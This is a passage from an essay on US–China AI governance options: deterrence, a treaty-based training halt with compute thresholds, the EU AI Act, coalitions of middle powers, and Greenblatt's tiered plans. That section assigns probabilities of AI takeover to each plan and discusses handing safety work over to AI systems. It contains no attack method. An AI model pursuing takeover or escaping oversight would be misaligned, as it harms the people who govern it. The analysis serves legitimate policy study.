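Deterrence doesn't require Washington and Beijing to sign anything, which is a big advantage. *5 Plan A scenarios* points out that no treaty created nuclear deterrence either. But nuclear deterrence concerns the use of existing weapons, and everybody can see when someone uses one. An AI project has no such obvious line, so an American company might see a training run as a routine upgrade while Chinese intelligence sees it as the start of superintelligence.

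Sabotage may also get harder as companies protect their systems better. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that governments might then have only missiles left, and that two nuclear powers would be threatening to bomb each other's data centres. The threat works mainly against large data centres. If developers learn to train dangerous models on a few hundred chips, a rival may not know what to attack. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq put more people and money into a secret nuclear weapons programme.

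Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would let a rival turn an AI lead into permanent dominance. If so, the danger of sabotage exists whether or not anyone adopts deterrence as a policy, and governments can only make the situation more or less stable. This is a good answer to people who would prefer a world without such threats, but a weaker one to the problem of mistakes. An accident like July's attack on Hugging Face could look like the sabotage that both governments had been threatening, so deterrence would make a working incident channel much more important.

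Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't reject deterrence completely. It might provide extra time, and cooperation could make better use of that time, as long as the threats don't create so much hostility that no one will cooperate.

### Agreeing to stop

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement for this halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think that superintelligence built with current methods could kill everyone, and that even a 10% chance of this would justify stopping.

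Their limits on training are strict:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to $10^{22}$ operations | Allowed without approval |
| Training with $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Training with more than $10^{24}$ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than $10^{23}$ operations | Banned |

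DeepSeek-V3, from 2024, took about $3\times10^{24}$ operations, so a developer could not train it under the agreement. People could still use existing models.

Governments would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to a declared site, where inspectors would monitor it. Even at full speed, the largest group outside these sites would need

$$\frac{10^{24}}{16\times989\times10^{12}}\approx6.3\times10^{7}\ \text{seconds}$$

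or about two years, to reach the banned amount. At a more realistic 40% of that speed, it would need five. The agreement would also ban research that makes AI more capable in general, because otherwise better methods would soon make the compute limit useless. Checking this would involve interviews and protection for whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think that is feasible because top AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers.

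The United States and China would each have a veto on an executive council. Other countries could join the council later, and Taiwan could accept inspections without signing the treaty, as it does for nuclear material. An inspection would need the whole council's approval, after which the country would have to open the suspected site within 24 hours. As long as the council has two members, either could block an inspection on its own territory. Doing so would look suspicious, and both governments would still have their own intelligence, but the power to block inspections is a serious weakness in a treaty between rivals.

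Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would give up the American lead, delay useful AI and risk leaking secrets. They also accept that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to sign it, so they suggest starting with transparency and measures to build trust, then adding limits as political will grows. The incident channel could be an early step, although a government can warn its rival about accidents for years without accepting a limit on training.

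Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project proposed a less drastic agreement in July 2026. In its scenario *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a "verified slowdown" in which several companies in several countries keep developing AI slowly. The plan also depends on extensive openness about research. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a METR employee, supports this openness in principle but says it would wipe out companies' valuable trade secrets and give away much of America's lead. It expects a more limited system of outside audits.

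Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that no division of power would suit both governments. For example, American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones. If both countries accepted the same limit, the United States would lose that advantage. If both cut their compute by half, the ratio would still be 16 to 1, and China would probably see the deal as containment. Better verification would not help them choose a ratio.

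Rivals have accepted unequal limits before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Britain, the United States and Japan battleships in a ratio of 5:5:3. It limited a costly naval race for more than a decade, but many Japanese officers resented the lower share, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. An unequal AI agreement might also last long enough to be useful, especially if it promised China a larger share later.

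### What could other countries do together?

Countries outside the rivalry could also try to steer AI as a group. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, made the general case for this in Davos in January 2026, urging medium-sized powers to act together instead of each making its own deal with a stronger country.

The European Union has the strongest legal power of these governments. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, including American and Chinese models on sale in the EU. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses a systemic risk. Its developer must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model and order the developer to restrict it or take it off the European market. It can also fine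 a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of $50 billion could have to pay up to $1.5 billion. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

Governments can change what a company does by restricting its access to customers. In 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. The service returned about a month later with clearer privacy information and a way for users to object to training on their data. A company may offer the same protection everywhere if that is cheaper than running two versions. But it can also withhold its products, as Meta did in 2024 with some new models in the EU.

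The AI Act is weaker against dangers inside a laboratory. It mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, and the model behind the July attack was not on sale anywhere. The Act also exempts military uses.

A wider coalition that included the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan could withhold lithography machines, memory and chip manufacturing as well as customers. It could also provide inspectors from a third country, which Washington and Beijing can't easily do for each other. But neutral inspectors are useful only when both rivals want them. In 1986 Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania offered to help monitor a halt to nuclear tests, and the United States did not take up the offer.

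American retaliation is the main danger for such a coalition. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. Europe needs those chips, and several supplier states need American military protection. Members could agree in advance to respond together if Washington punished one of them, but this promise would be hard to keep. The coalition therefore has a better chance of securing safety tests and incident reports than of making either great power stop.

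### Plans for different amounts of political will

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) of Redwood Research asks how much time the available political will would provide for safety work, rather than choosing one strategy for every situation.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
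| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with limited compute | Very little |
| E | Almost nobody | None |

Under Plan C, the company uses its lead to work on alignment and then quickly hands further work over to AI systems, even if the arrangements are imperfect. Under Plan D, the team tries to get as much safety research as possible out of the models before a handover. Greenblatt puts the risk that AI takes over at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are personal estimates, but the ranking is plausible.

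He thinks most effort should go into Plans C and D because they are closer to the situation that developers are likely to face. The numbers show what this depends on. Suppose Plan D has a 40% chance of being the relevant one, and better methods would cut its risk by five percentage points. The overall risk falls by two points. If campaigners could instead move ten percentage points of probability from Plan E to Plan A, the overall risk would fall by

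$$0.10\times(75-7)=6.8\ \text{percentage points}$$

Persuading governments would then be worth more than three times as much. Focusing on C and D therefore makes sense only if persuading governments is much harder than improving safety methods, or if someone else is better placed to do the persuading. So a researcher inside Anthropic and a diplomat could both follow Greenblatt's reasoning and choose different work.

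Plans also need preparation before political will appears. A company that expects Plan D could still agree now with outside auditors on what they would inspect during a slowdown, because after an accident it may have only weeks to reach that agreement.

### The disagreements behind the choice

People who expect dangerous systems within two years have to rely mostly on levers that already exist. *The scramble* points out that treaties usually take many years to put into operation, because hundreds of experts have to settle definitions and checks. Given ten years, governments could develop better verification and pass laws. The evidence on timing is mostly forecasts. Scher and colleagues cite experts whose median forecasts for AI that automates AI research range from 2028 to 2033, and in the AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without a deal. Both groups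 want to slow AI down, so their choice of forecasts deserves some caution. Measurements of how much AI speeds up whole research projects would be better evidence than the share of code it writes, because a company can produce far more code without making discoveries much faster.

The American lead affects how much a careful leader could do alone. The estimated lead of roughly seven to nine months would be enough for Greenblatt's Plan C but not for Plan B, which calls for one to three years. That lead is over China, however, and the leading American company may be only a few months ahead of the next one. The lead also depends on how well companies protect it. In September American agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and others of extracting huge amounts of data from American models, The Straits Times reported. Blocking such distillation could extend the lead without American companies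 having to speed up.

China has a mixed record of keeping agreements. In 2015 Xi promised Barack Obama that China would not hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Security companies saw fewer attacks for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. The Montreal Protocol is a more hopeful example. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of a banned CFC were rising again, and later measurements traced much of the rise to eastern China. The authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had dropped sharply. China complied better when outsiders could measure violations and the government had little to gain from them. Beijing also has reason to doubt American promises, since Trump left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018 while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.

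People who fear concentrated power more than a loss of control over AI have reason to worry about both the lead-first strategy, which could leave one government or company with an overwhelming advantage, and a halt, which requires states to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that without a halt perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence. The historical evidence on monitoring is mixed. Nuclear inspectors have visited civilian sites for decades without becoming a general surveillance service, but after the attacks of September 2001 the United States secretly collected its own citizens' phone records in bulk for years. Someone with these worries might still support a halt with strict limits on monitoring, a clear end and more than two governments on its council. The MIRI draft allows for a larger council but leaves open the conditions for ending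 the halt.
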